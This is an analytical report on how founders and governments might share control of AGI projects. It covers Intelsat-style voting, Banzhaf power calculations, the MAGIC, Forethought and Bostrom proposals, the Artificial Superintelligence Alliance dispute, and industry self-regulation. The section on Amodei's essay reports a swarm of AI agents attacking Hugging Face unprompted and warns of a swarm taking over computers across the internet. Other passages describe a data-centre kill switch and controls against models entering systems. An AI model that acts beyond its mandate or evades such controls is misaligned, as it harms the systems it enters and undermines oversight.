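Under the first agreement, Comsat cast the American votes and, as manager, drew up the budget, recommended which satellites to build and chose most of the contractors. The other members' main check was that Comsat needed the committee's approval, with the 12.5% margin, for any contract above $500,000. An AGI founder who had most of the votes and also ran the research would be in much the same position, and partners could ask to approve large training runs in a similar way.

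Members did not have to pay more if costs rose above the first estimate. Others could pay the unpaid share and receive the votes that came with it. In an AGI project whose costs grew every year, that rule would steadily shift votes towards the richest members.

New members diluted the existing members' shares, but the 1964 agreement limited newcomers to 17% in total. The American share therefore could not fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%, until the permanent terms took effect. These terms capped any governor's votes at 40% and divided the excess equally among the other governors. They also added an assembly in which each state had one vote, as at CERN. On the board, the United States needed the support of three other governors to defeat a proposal, because all but three of the governors could pass one however few votes they held.

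Forethought describes this as a trade. The United States got control of the early decisions, above all the choice of satellite, and accepted less influence later. The Europeans could not build a rival system, so they took a weak position in exchange for a promise to renegotiate once their technology had improved.

A founder could accept the same bargain, starting with a majority and agreeing to give it up on a set date. In 2017, Musk offered OpenAI's other founders something like the first half of this bargain, but his proposal set no deadline. Intelsat's members aimed to have permanent terms in force by January 1970 but were three years late, and the old terms applied in the meantime. Such a delay favours whoever has the majority, so an AGI agreement should state that the founder's extra votes lapse on the set date whether or not the new terms are ready.

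### How often a vote is decisive

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by how often a member's vote is decisive. Calculating it involves listing every combination of members that could pass a proposal and marking, in each one, the members without whom the proposal would fail. A member's index is its share of all the marks.

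Suppose A has 40 votes and B, C and D have 20 each.

| Members in favour | Votes | Decisive if the quota is 51 | Decisive if the quota is 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and one other (three ways) | 60 | Both | Proposal fails |
| A and two others (three ways) | 80 | A | All three |
| B, C and D | 60 | All three | Proposal fails |
| All four | 100 | Nobody | A |

At a quota of 51, A is decisive six times and each of the other three members twice, for a total of twelve. A therefore has 50% of the power and each of the others about 16.7%. At a quota of 67, A is decisive four times and each of the others still twice, for a total of ten. A's share falls to 40% and each of the others' rises to 20%, even though nothing can now pass without A.

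A higher quota can reduce a large member's index while giving it a veto. It also makes the group less able to act, because only four of the sixteen possible combinations of members can pass a proposal at 67, compared with eight at 51. The index measures only how members divide the power to decide, so it has to be read alongside how often they can reach a decision.

Under simple majority, a member with 50.1% of the votes has a power index of 100%, because it is decisive in every winning combination and no other member ever is. The other 49.9% of the votes therefore carry no power. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the company's general votes.

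The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but in practice members ally with some partners more often than others. If B and C always vote together, the example has three blocs, with 40, 40 and 20 votes. Any two of them can reach the quota of 51, so each has a third of the power. A's power falls from 50% to 33%, and D's doubles even though its votes are unchanged. European governments weakened the United States' position in a similar way by negotiating as a bloc over Intelsat.

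### MAGIC: one project and a ban on the rest

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Its member states would forbid any other training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require cloud-computing companies to enforce the limit. MAGIC would start with systems no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. It would build more capable systems only if it succeeded. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

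MAGIC's members would share its results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first results to be scientific advances, such as new medicines, which cost little to share with one more country. If MAGIC later built general systems that could do much of the economy's work, members would also divide the profits. Smaller countries would gain some say over a technology that a few companies now control.

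The paper sets no vote shares or quota. *Taking control* (2023), a later account of the plan, says that MAGIC would allow "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI and that innovation would wait until world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. The main governance question is how they would reach that judgement. If a hundred countries had one vote each, 51 with no AI industry could decide when research resumed. If votes depended on computing power, the United States and China might each be able to block the other.

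Founders would give up more under MAGIC than under any other plan considered here. They would lose all eight powers over frontier models and keep only narrow products, such as systems that read medical scans or detect fraud. A founder who joined MAGIC would have to pass background checks, sign a non-compete clause, and work in a sealed facility as one researcher among many.

Hausenloy and colleagues hope that MAGIC's funding, reputation and exclusive access to computing power would attract the best researchers. They do not offer founders compensation, and they leave political feasibility aside. Founders would comply because the law required it, starting with national bans in the United States and a few other countries. A founder who fears AGI but expects rivals to carry on if she stops might still welcome the ban, because making everyone stop would remove much of her reason for racing.

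### Forethought's project: an American majority with limits

Forethought's plan is closer to Intelsat. The United States would get 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the project's limits on training, half split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies and individuals could buy shares and receive profits, but only countries would vote.

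The United States would hold all the voting power on ordinary questions (a Banzhaf index of 100%). Allies would have power only over major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Forethought's draft treaty lists more of these major decisions, including the choice of contractor, the transfer of intellectual property to a company, and amendments, but it does not require six founding members to agree.

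That omission could undo most of the protection. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. If the treaty counted votes on that basis, the United States would have 52/77 of them, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could act alone to choose the contractor, release the weights and amend the treaty. With the second test, it would also need five of the other eight founding members. Its voting-power index on major decisions would fall from 100% to about 25%, and each of the eight would have about 9%.

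Forethought also describes the United States as having 52% of the votes, which would avoid the problem if the treaty fixed that figure. Intelsat's 1964 rule is more reliable because it required a margin beyond the largest member's votes, however many those were. The same rule would also constrain a dominant founder. Musk has about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, so he could meet a two-thirds requirement by himself, but under an Intelsat-style margin he would need the support of shareholders with another 12.5% of the votes.

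An existing founder's prospects would depend heavily on whether their company won the contract. The winner would run the research, and the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. But the project would own the resulting models, and the governments would limit the values that the company trained into them and decide when to deploy them. A losing company would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. This limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so it would leave far more commercial work outside the project. Inspectors would also check that the losing company was not building AI that could meaningfully automate AI research. Its founder could buy shares in the project but would get no vote.

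A founder bidding for the contract would also want to protect the code her company already owned. Within the satellite system, Intelsat's members could use inventions made under its contracts without paying royalties, but contractors could charge reasonable fees for technology they had brought with them. The same rule would let an AGI company keep its existing training methods while the consortium owned the new weights. Members would need a licence to the founder's code that continued if she left, because otherwise she could stop the project by withdrawing the code.

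The United States would gain money, researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Forethought thinks allies could also apply pressure, because the machines that print the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands and American companies depend on several other countries for parts of the supply chain. Allies would join because the likely alternative is an American project in which they have no say. Forethought acknowledges that none of this seems likely in ordinary politics, but governments might accept much more if they believed AGI was close.

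The draft treaty has no terms for leaving, and it needs them. A country that left an AGI project would take home researchers who knew how to build the next model, and perhaps keep chips on its own territory, whereas a country that left Intelsat could not take a satellite with it. Dividing the encrypted weights helps, because six of the nine founding members would have to agree to unlock them. The treaty would still need to settle what a departing member owes and whether it can start its own project. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a consortium of blockchain-based AI projects, faced these questions when a member left in 2025.

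### Open global investment: shares for the world

Bostrom would leave AGI with companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. In his most detailed example, a single American company has three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes could be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and the company could give the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties. Each foreign country and its citizens might be able to own up to 20%.

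Bostrom offers these numbers only as illustrations, but they show that control of the company could depend heavily on who gets the founder shares. If all other shares had one vote, a founder with about 0.1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares would have a majority. With 1%, she would have about 91% of the votes, while a country that had bought the full 20% would have less than 2%. A limit on national holdings protects the company from foreign control but does not limit the founder's power. If three independent parties, such as the founder, a charity and a group of governments, each got a third of the 1,000-vote shares, any two could outvote the third.

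The main outside check in this model is the host government. Bostrom describes "a kind of dual veto", in which the company can refuse to build a product and the government can forbid its release. If each independently misjudged harmful and good models 5% of the time, both would approve a harmful model only 0.25% of the time, but at least one would block a good model about 10% of the time. The protection weakens if the company's leader and the head of government are allies.

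Other governments would have weaker tools. They could vote their shares and regulate the company's products at home. If the company were a public benefit corporation, they could also sue it in American courts for neglecting its purpose. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory.

Founders would give up the least under this model. They would have to publish more about their business, accept a more active board and perhaps let officials monitor the company from inside. Bostrom lists reasons founders might resist a stock market listing, including leaks of strategy to competitors, lawsuits and pressure from activist investors. He estimates that compliance would cost only about $100 million a year for a company worth hundreds of billions. Founder shares address the worry about losing control, and both SpaceX and Anthropic used versions of them when they listed in 2026.

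In return, founders would get access to far more capital and some protection from nationalisation. Governments would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes, and investors in many countries would have a financial reason to hold governments to those promises. Bostrom expects companies to prefer this to doing contract work for an international project. In the version with a single company, the founders of rival companies might disagree, because that company could buy them out with the government's help and they would lose all eight powers.

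### Objections and replies

Bostrom objects that international organisations are often slow and may be unable to run a competitive AGI project. Forethought replies that its plan gives other countries influence over only a few decisions and lets the United States run everything else. Intelsat's record partly supports this reply. Its first agreement was signed two years after the American law that began the effort, and its network covered the globe five years later. But American companies and agencies already had the technology, and no competitor was close behind. Two years is also a long time in AI, so an AGI treaty would probably have to exist in draft before a crisis made governments willing to sign it. Forethought's plan also involves a trade-off, because the more say other countries have, the slower the project becomes.

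Writers on these plans worry about leaks. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries, some with diplomatic protection, could keep its models secret. Hausenloy and colleagues would cut the facility off from the internet and divide the work so that few people see all of it. Many countries would join the ban, but only a small group would have access to the most sensitive research. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people and stayed secret from the public until the end of the war. Soviet spies inside it still passed details of the bomb to Moscow, which weakens the precedent. Forethought would start with a small group of countries, five of which already share intelligence.

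High quotas also risk deadlock. Intelsat's members made most of their decisions unanimously, and the 60-day rule resolved some of the rest. A similar rule would be dangerous for AGI if it made releasing a model easier after a delay. Members therefore need to decide what happens when they cannot agree. Without such a rule, a deadlock would block a model's release but would also let a training run continue when some members want to halt it.

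Bostrom describes a switch that could make halting easier. Several countries each send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With Forethought's nine founding members and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending them to shut the data centres down. With a minimum of seven, any three could do it. Raising the minimum gives a worried minority more weight but makes the project easier to obstruct. The switch works only if the country hosting the data centres cannot disable it.

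A single project also concentrates power, which Forethought lists among its main hesitations. It answers that democratic governments would each fear domination by the others and insist on checks, whereas a purely American project might have none. That is a good argument for a coalition over one government, but a weaker one for a coalition over several competing companies. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each directing its own research, though this would weaken security somewhat.

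Open global investment is more vulnerable to the charge that it entrenches early owners. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong would accept Bostrom's proposal only if the company massively diluted or redistributed existing shareholders' stakes, so that a few early investors did not keep most of the votes. Bostrom does not propose this, and it would remove much of the founders' reason to agree. He argues that his proposal should be compared with realistic alternatives, such as an American government project that would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere.

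Bostrom supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Taxes and charitable shareholders would spread the gains further. But these figures measure ownership, and the reader's complaint was about votes. If a founder's 0.1% stake carried a majority of the votes, voting power would be far more unequal than profits, and the rest of the world could not overrule her even if it bought all the remaining shares.

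## The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Three founder-led projects formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in 2024 with the declared aim of building AGI and then superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Ben Goertzel, the designer of OpenCog, leads the AI marketplace SingularityNET. Humayun Sheikh, an early investor in DeepMind, founded Fetch.ai, which makes software agents that act for their users. Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon founded Ocean Protocol, which lets people share and sell data. The projects combined their cryptocurrencies but little else, although the founders called the alliance a merger. Ocean left after eighteen months, and Fetch.ai sued Ocean's founders.

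### How token votes work

A crypto token is an entry in a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single company can alter it. Whoever has the secret key to a wallet can send its tokens to someone else. A project can create, or mint, its own tokens, accept them as payment for its services and sell them to raise money. People also trade tokens on exchanges, as they do shares, hoping the price will rise. But a token usually gives its holder no claim on profits and no legal right to elect directors.

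Many projects let token holders vote on proposals, usually with one vote per token. Software may carry out the result automatically, or the project's leaders may just promise to follow it. Low turnout favours large holders. Someone who votes with 20% of all tokens has a majority if fewer than 40% are used to vote.

Turnout in governance votes can be very low. According to White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*, only two wallets voted on a proposal to shut down Abracadabra, the project behind a digital currency called Magic Internet Money. An earlier vote with similarly low turnout had put a new group in charge, and days later about $500,000 of the currency was sold from the project's treasury wallets.

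### Three tokens become one

Fetch.ai's token, FET, became the common currency. The founders planned to rename it ASI, though it still traded as FET in September 2026. Fetch.ai set out the terms in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). The projects would mint 1.48 billion new tokens for holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN, who could swap their tokens at fixed rates with no deadline. The table gives the rates and each community's implied share.

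| Community | Old tokens | New tokens for each old one | Share of common supply | Vote on the merger | Council seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch.ai | 1.15 billion | 1 | 44% | 99.8% in favour of the first proposal | 1 |
| SingularityNET | 2.0 billion | 0.433350 | 33% | "Significant majority" in favour | 1 |
| Ocean | 1.41 billion | 0.433226 | 23% | None | 2 |

The founders fixed each community's share using the three tokens' supply and market value on a single day, 25 March 2024. If each community had voted as a bloc, any two could have outvoted the third, so Ocean's 23% would have carried as much power as Fetch.ai's 44% under the Banzhaf index of voting power.

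Fetch.ai's holders voted first, on three proposals. The first covered the new name for the network and its token, according to FXStreet (2024). CoinGape reported that Fetch.ai called the vote its largest by participation, but that comparison with its earlier votes doesn't give the fraction of tokens that took part. If only a tenth did, 99.8% approval would mean support from about 10% of the supply. According to CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance*, SingularityNET described its own result as a "significant majority", which is even harder to interpret without a turnout figure.

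Ocean's holders apparently had no vote, although the founders had said that all three communities would. *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), Fetch.ai's announcement of the merger's approval, names only its own community and SingularityNET's. According to a post on the crypto exchange Binance, Ocean needed no vote because it had given up control over minting OCEAN. The merger required no new OCEAN tokens, whereas FET's supply had to more than double. But the merger tied the price of OCEAN to another project's currency, and OCEAN's holders might have wanted a say in that.

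The projects postponed the token merger from 13 June to 15 July 2024 to give exchanges and other partners time to prepare, as they explained in *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger* (2024). CoinDesk dates the first phase to 1 July. A fourth project, CUDOS, later joined, and the investment firm 21Shares (2025) listed it alongside the three founding members.

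### What the founders kept

Sheikh became chairman of the alliance's governing council and Goertzel its chief executive, with Ocean's McConaghy and Pon in the other two seats. If the council decided by simple majority and Sheikh had no tie-breaking vote, Ocean may have had a veto, even though it brought in fewer tokens than Fetch.ai or SingularityNET.

That veto covered very little. The council was to monitor and guide the merged token network, according to the joint press release in ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*. Each project's foundation stayed a separate legal entity with its own leaders, staff and treasury, and the founders promised that each was "still free to do as they like".

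No founder gave up any of the eight powers that an AGI founder can hold over his own project. Each foundation continued to choose its research, hire its staff and spend its money. The founders expected that two teams might work on the same topic by different methods. They hoped to use the common token to obtain chips and energy, but did not require any member to contribute computing power. Each foundation also kept its own code and could release or halt its own systems. The founders appointed themselves to the council and announced no election to replace them. Only the rules of the token now depended on other people, and even there, FET's holders had approved the main change before the merger.

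The law firm Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024) compares the alliance to a corporate joint venture. But the alliance's members contributed their currencies and kept almost everything else, so although the arrangement was called a merger, they shared less authority than partners in a pooled research project.

The founders valued the combined tokens at $7.5 billion, less than half of what SpaceX later spent on AI computing in one quarter. That figure was the market value of every token, including those outsiders owned, so it was not money the alliance could spend. A member foundation could sell tokens from its own treasury to buy chips for research, but selling many tokens would lower the price for everyone else, including its partners. The founders had given nobody the authority to limit these sales.

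### Ocean's withdrawal

By 2025 the members had a company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd., based in Singapore according to CryptoRank. On 9 October 2025 Ocean removed the directors it had appointed to the company's board and immediately resigned as a member. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean wanted to control its own token's supply and funding again. Ocean planned to use some of its profits to buy back OCEAN. Holders had already converted 81% of the OCEAN supply into FET, and about 37,000 wallets still held the remaining 270 million OCEAN.

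According to Hayes in *Beyond the Token Merger*, Ocean also complained that the alliance was slow and bureaucratic. Ocean said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert all its treasury tokens into FET, and that it had refused because the treasury of oceanDAO, a related organisation, belonged to an independent third party. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute Ocean's description of the alliance.

The remaining directors replied in a statement from Superintelligence Alliance that Ocean appeared to have broken its contract with the other two projects, especially by inviting exchanges to list OCEAN separately again. They suspended the conversion of OCEAN into FET and took legal advice on compensation. They also asked their lawyers whether the alliance's token holders could decide what to do with 110 million FET that OCEAN holders had not yet claimed, including whether to destroy them.

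The directors had a good reason to suspend the swap. The founders had promised both a permanent exchange rate and the freedom to leave, which together let OCEAN holders keep the gains from independence and pass part of the losses to the projects Ocean had left. Suppose FET trades at 50 cents, so that one OCEAN converts into about 22 cents' worth of FET. If an independent OCEAN rises to 30 cents, its holders keep it. If it falls to 10 cents, they swap it and more than double their money, while the extra FET in circulation dilutes the holdings of everyone else.

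But the suspension also hurt people who had taken no part in Ocean's decision and had relied on the promise that they could swap at any time. A vote to destroy the unclaimed tokens, about 4% of the common supply, would have been worse. Destroying them would have slightly increased the share of every FET holder who voted, while the OCEAN holders who stood to lose would have had no vote unless they also owned FET.

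A token alliance could set a notice period, as Intelsat did, along with a deadline for token swaps and a reserve for holders who have not yet converted. Members should agree on these terms before the merger, when nobody knows which of them will want to leave.

### The fight over the community tokens

A larger dispute concerned tokens that Ocean had set aside for its community. In May 2023 it minted 719 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, to a wallet that several keyholders controlled jointly. The Superintelligence Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* quotes Ocean's description of the tokens as "for community incentives". It also cites a joint paper from April 2024 in which the three projects expected to keep using about 700 million OCEAN for these incentives.

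These tokens were supposedly the responsibility of oceanDAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group meant to run on software and its members' votes instead of managers. In June 2025 oceanDAO transferred its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands company with Bruce Pon as its only director. On 1 July the keyholders converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET. This was more than half of all the OCEAN converted to FET by October.

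Ocean acknowledges the conversion, but the two sides disagree about who owned the tokens and whether anyone else had a right to stop the sale. In a post collected by the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps, Sheikh accused Ocean's leaders of enriching themselves at their community's expense. He also offered a $250,000 bounty for information about oceanDAO's wallet, Unchained reported.

On 4 November, Fetch.ai's company Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a class action in a federal court in New York. CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* lists the defendants as Pon, McConaghy, a third co-founder named Christina Pon, and Ocean's three organisations. The plaintiffs allege that the founders called oceanDAO autonomous while a small group controlled it. They say that FET and AGIX holders approved the merger believing the community tokens were only for rewards, and that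 the defendants then sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the circulating supply. They want damages, the return of any profits and a court order undoing the transactions.

Ocean replies that its foundation does not control oceanDAO. In a post on 27 October, it argued that the tokens belong to Ocean Expeditions, which is not a party to the merger agreement. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, told CryptoSlate that the lawsuit seemed "designed for consumption on social media".

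Ocean could be right about the contract. If so, its partners made a serious mistake by signing an agreement with the foundation while 47% of all OCEAN was in a wallet whose keyholders had not signed. Anyone joining a consortium should find out who holds the assets and get that party's signature too. But Pon co-founded Ocean, sat on the alliance's council and became the sole director of the company that received the tokens, which makes it harder to believe that the organisations were independent of each other.

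The alliance asked Ocean who had chosen the keyholders and whether any community vote had authorised the conversion. A vote might not have restrained the keyholders, because if they could vote with the pool's tokens, they would have won any ballot of OCEAN holders in 2024 unless the owners of about 88% of the remaining tokens voted against them. Projects that weight votes by token holdings can prevent this by barring treasury tokens from voting.

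The amount of money involved is also unclear. Ocean says Ocean Expeditions raised about $22.4 million for its community, while the plaintiffs put the gains at over $100 million. Bubblemaps counted nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, sent to Binance or a private trading firm by 14 October. These transfers suggest sales but do not prove them. If the defendants sold 263 million FET and raised only $22.4 million, they received about 9 cents per token, far below the market price. At least one of these figures must therefore be wrong or incomplete.

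Ocean's sales can explain only part of the other holders' losses. FET was worth about $2.85 when the founders announced the merger. Bubblemaps' valuations imply that the price had fallen to about 67 cents by the conversion in July 2025 and 44 cents by mid-October, so most of the fall came before the alleged sales began. The whole crypto market also crashed on 10 October.

Even so, the merger had changed who bore the losses from such sales. When the pool was 47% of all OCEAN, its controllers bore about 47 cents of every dollar that a sale cut from the token's total value. After the conversion, they held only 11% of all FET, and other holders bore the remaining 89% of the loss. Sharing a currency had made it cheaper for the keyholders to sell, and the alliance had no common authority to limit them. Even a simple cap of 0.5% of the supply a month for each member would have helped, because selling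 263 million FET would then have taken at least 20 months.

In February 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no jurisdiction over founders based in Romania and Germany or over a decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. Law360 lists no later ruling or settlement.

### The alliance in late 2026

Goertzel said after the lawsuit that the alliance was still making progress towards decentralised AGI. But its planned blockchain, ASI:Chain, was still in developer testing in July 2026, according to Hayes.

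In September a thief took 8.7 million FET from Fetch.ai's bridge, the software that moves its tokens between blockchains. Toon (2026), in *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET*, reports that the same attacker minted 900 million counterfeit AGIX and large amounts of three other tokens. The attacker made about $2.25 million and also emptied 16 wallets, four of which investigators had earlier linked to staff at SingularityNET or NuNet, another project in the alliance's network. White, in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, notes that the attack suggests significant access to all three companies' systems. The projects evidently shared security risks even though they had kept their leadership separate. Most of the signing keys were still unchanged when Toon wrote.

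### Why laboratories would find it harder to separate

The alliance's history is weak evidence of how founders would share control of a leading AI laboratory. Its members never had to decide together whether to release a dangerous model, so nobody found out whether Goertzel or Sheikh would accept being outvoted on one. They also argued mainly over tokens, which a court can value and order repaid. Anyone could trace the 286 million FET on a public ledger, but outsiders might see no sign that a partner had copied model weights.

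Ocean could resign in a day because its foundation had kept its own researchers, code and treasury. A laboratory that had pooled its staff would have to persuade them to come back, and one that relied on a partner's data centres could immediately lose its computing power. If two laboratories had trained a model together, neither could easily prove that it had deleted its copy.

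## Cooperation that leaves each company in control

The leading AI companies have started to write common safety rules and let outsiders inspect their work, but each company still decides what it trains and releases. They have not pooled staff, data centres or model weights, so they have not had to plan how they would separate. This is the loosest arrangement on the scale from shared standards to full merger, and a founder can join it without giving up any votes.

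Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for safety research and good practice. In its founding statement, *Our purpose*, the Forum promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds but left the charter, funding and executive board to the four companies. The Forum then created a fund for outside researchers who design tests for dangerous capabilities, as it announced in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The fund has made two rounds of grants and will spend its remaining money on narrow projects, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The companies did not announce any power for the Forum to delay a member's model.

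### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more on 12 September 2026, when he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). AI had been helping to build its own successors since roughly the summer, and he feared this could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models, without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

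Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but developers would take longer to make each model safe. He believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

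The race model from 2013 shows why the evaluators come first. In the earlier example, the leading team had a capability of 1.8 and the second team 1.5. If both took every precaution, the leader would still win, by 0.8 to 0.5, and its AI would be safe. But the second team could win by secretly cutting its safety level below 0.7, so each team needs a way to know that the other is keeping the agreement.

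Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race, but objected to industry self-regulation and pointed out that Anthropic was winning. The example supports his suspicion of self-regulation, because a slowdown that binds every company equally leaves the leader in front.

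### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI disclosed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The talks had begun before the essay came out, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that he expected industry to provide most of the money.

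The three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. Officials then told the companies to agree among themselves, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial site, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

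The proposed body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, its rules would cover how outsiders test a model before launch, how developers report safety incidents, and which independent auditors qualify. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of that work.

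Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation director. Either would bring expertise but also a conflict of interest, because METR might seek certification from the authority and Christiano helps oversee one of the companies it would judge. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates.

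The companies had apparently announced no board, budget or launch by early December. They also hadn't explained how the authority would enforce its standards, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, is also a private body funded by its industry. But by law, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA can demand documents and testimony, fine members, and suspend or expel them. An expelled firm has to give up most of its business, because that business requires membership.

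The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel one firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA's board also has more public members than industry members.

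A voluntary AI authority would have none of this legal force. Suppose its standards would delay a model by two months, and the developer expects the model to earn $3 billion a month. Complying would then cost $6 billion. If resigning from the authority would cost only $1 billion in lost customers and reputation, the developer would do better to resign. But if non-members could not legally sell such models, resigning would cost it the whole business.

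The companies could create some of that pressure by contract. Each might deposit $10 billion with a custodian and forfeit it if an independent arbitrator found that the company had broken the rules or left to avoid them. Large customers and insurers could also insist on certified models. But a founder would have to agree to the deposit before knowing which of her models the authority might hold back.

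Developers who never join are a further problem, and the authority's first round of assessments was expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers. Suppose six developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is about 26%. If three join and their risk falls to 1% each, the overall chance falls only to 17%, because the three outsiders still account for most of it. If all six join, it falls to about 6%.

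The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written in July, predicted that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on its design. Dropping the government's role was a major design choice. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also preferred independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. But an independent body can still have legal powers, as FINRA does.

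### The White House Accord

President Trump endorsed a different form of self-regulation on 29 September, when he signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

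The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force and accepted a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| A safety team of its own staff | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
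| A public schedule for building technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
| Basic company rules for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal only) | End of January 2027 |

The controls should stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work, and the board committees only have to "aim" to meet.

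Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties under the Accord. Listed American companies also choose their own financial auditors, but a public oversight board inspects those auditors and can bar them. AI safety auditors have no equivalent oversight yet, though certification by the Standards Authority might provide part of it.

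The review's effect depends on who controls each company's board. Musk and Zuckerberg can vote out directors who receive a critical report. At Anthropic and OpenAI, where a trust and a foundation choose most of the directors, the same report could reach directors the chief executive cannot dismiss. The Accord does not change any of these arrangements.

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. Its members do have powers in their other posts. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as one of the task force's heads. The FTC has often treated a company's broken promise to consumers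 as deception, and it might do the same if a signatory advertised an audit that never took place.

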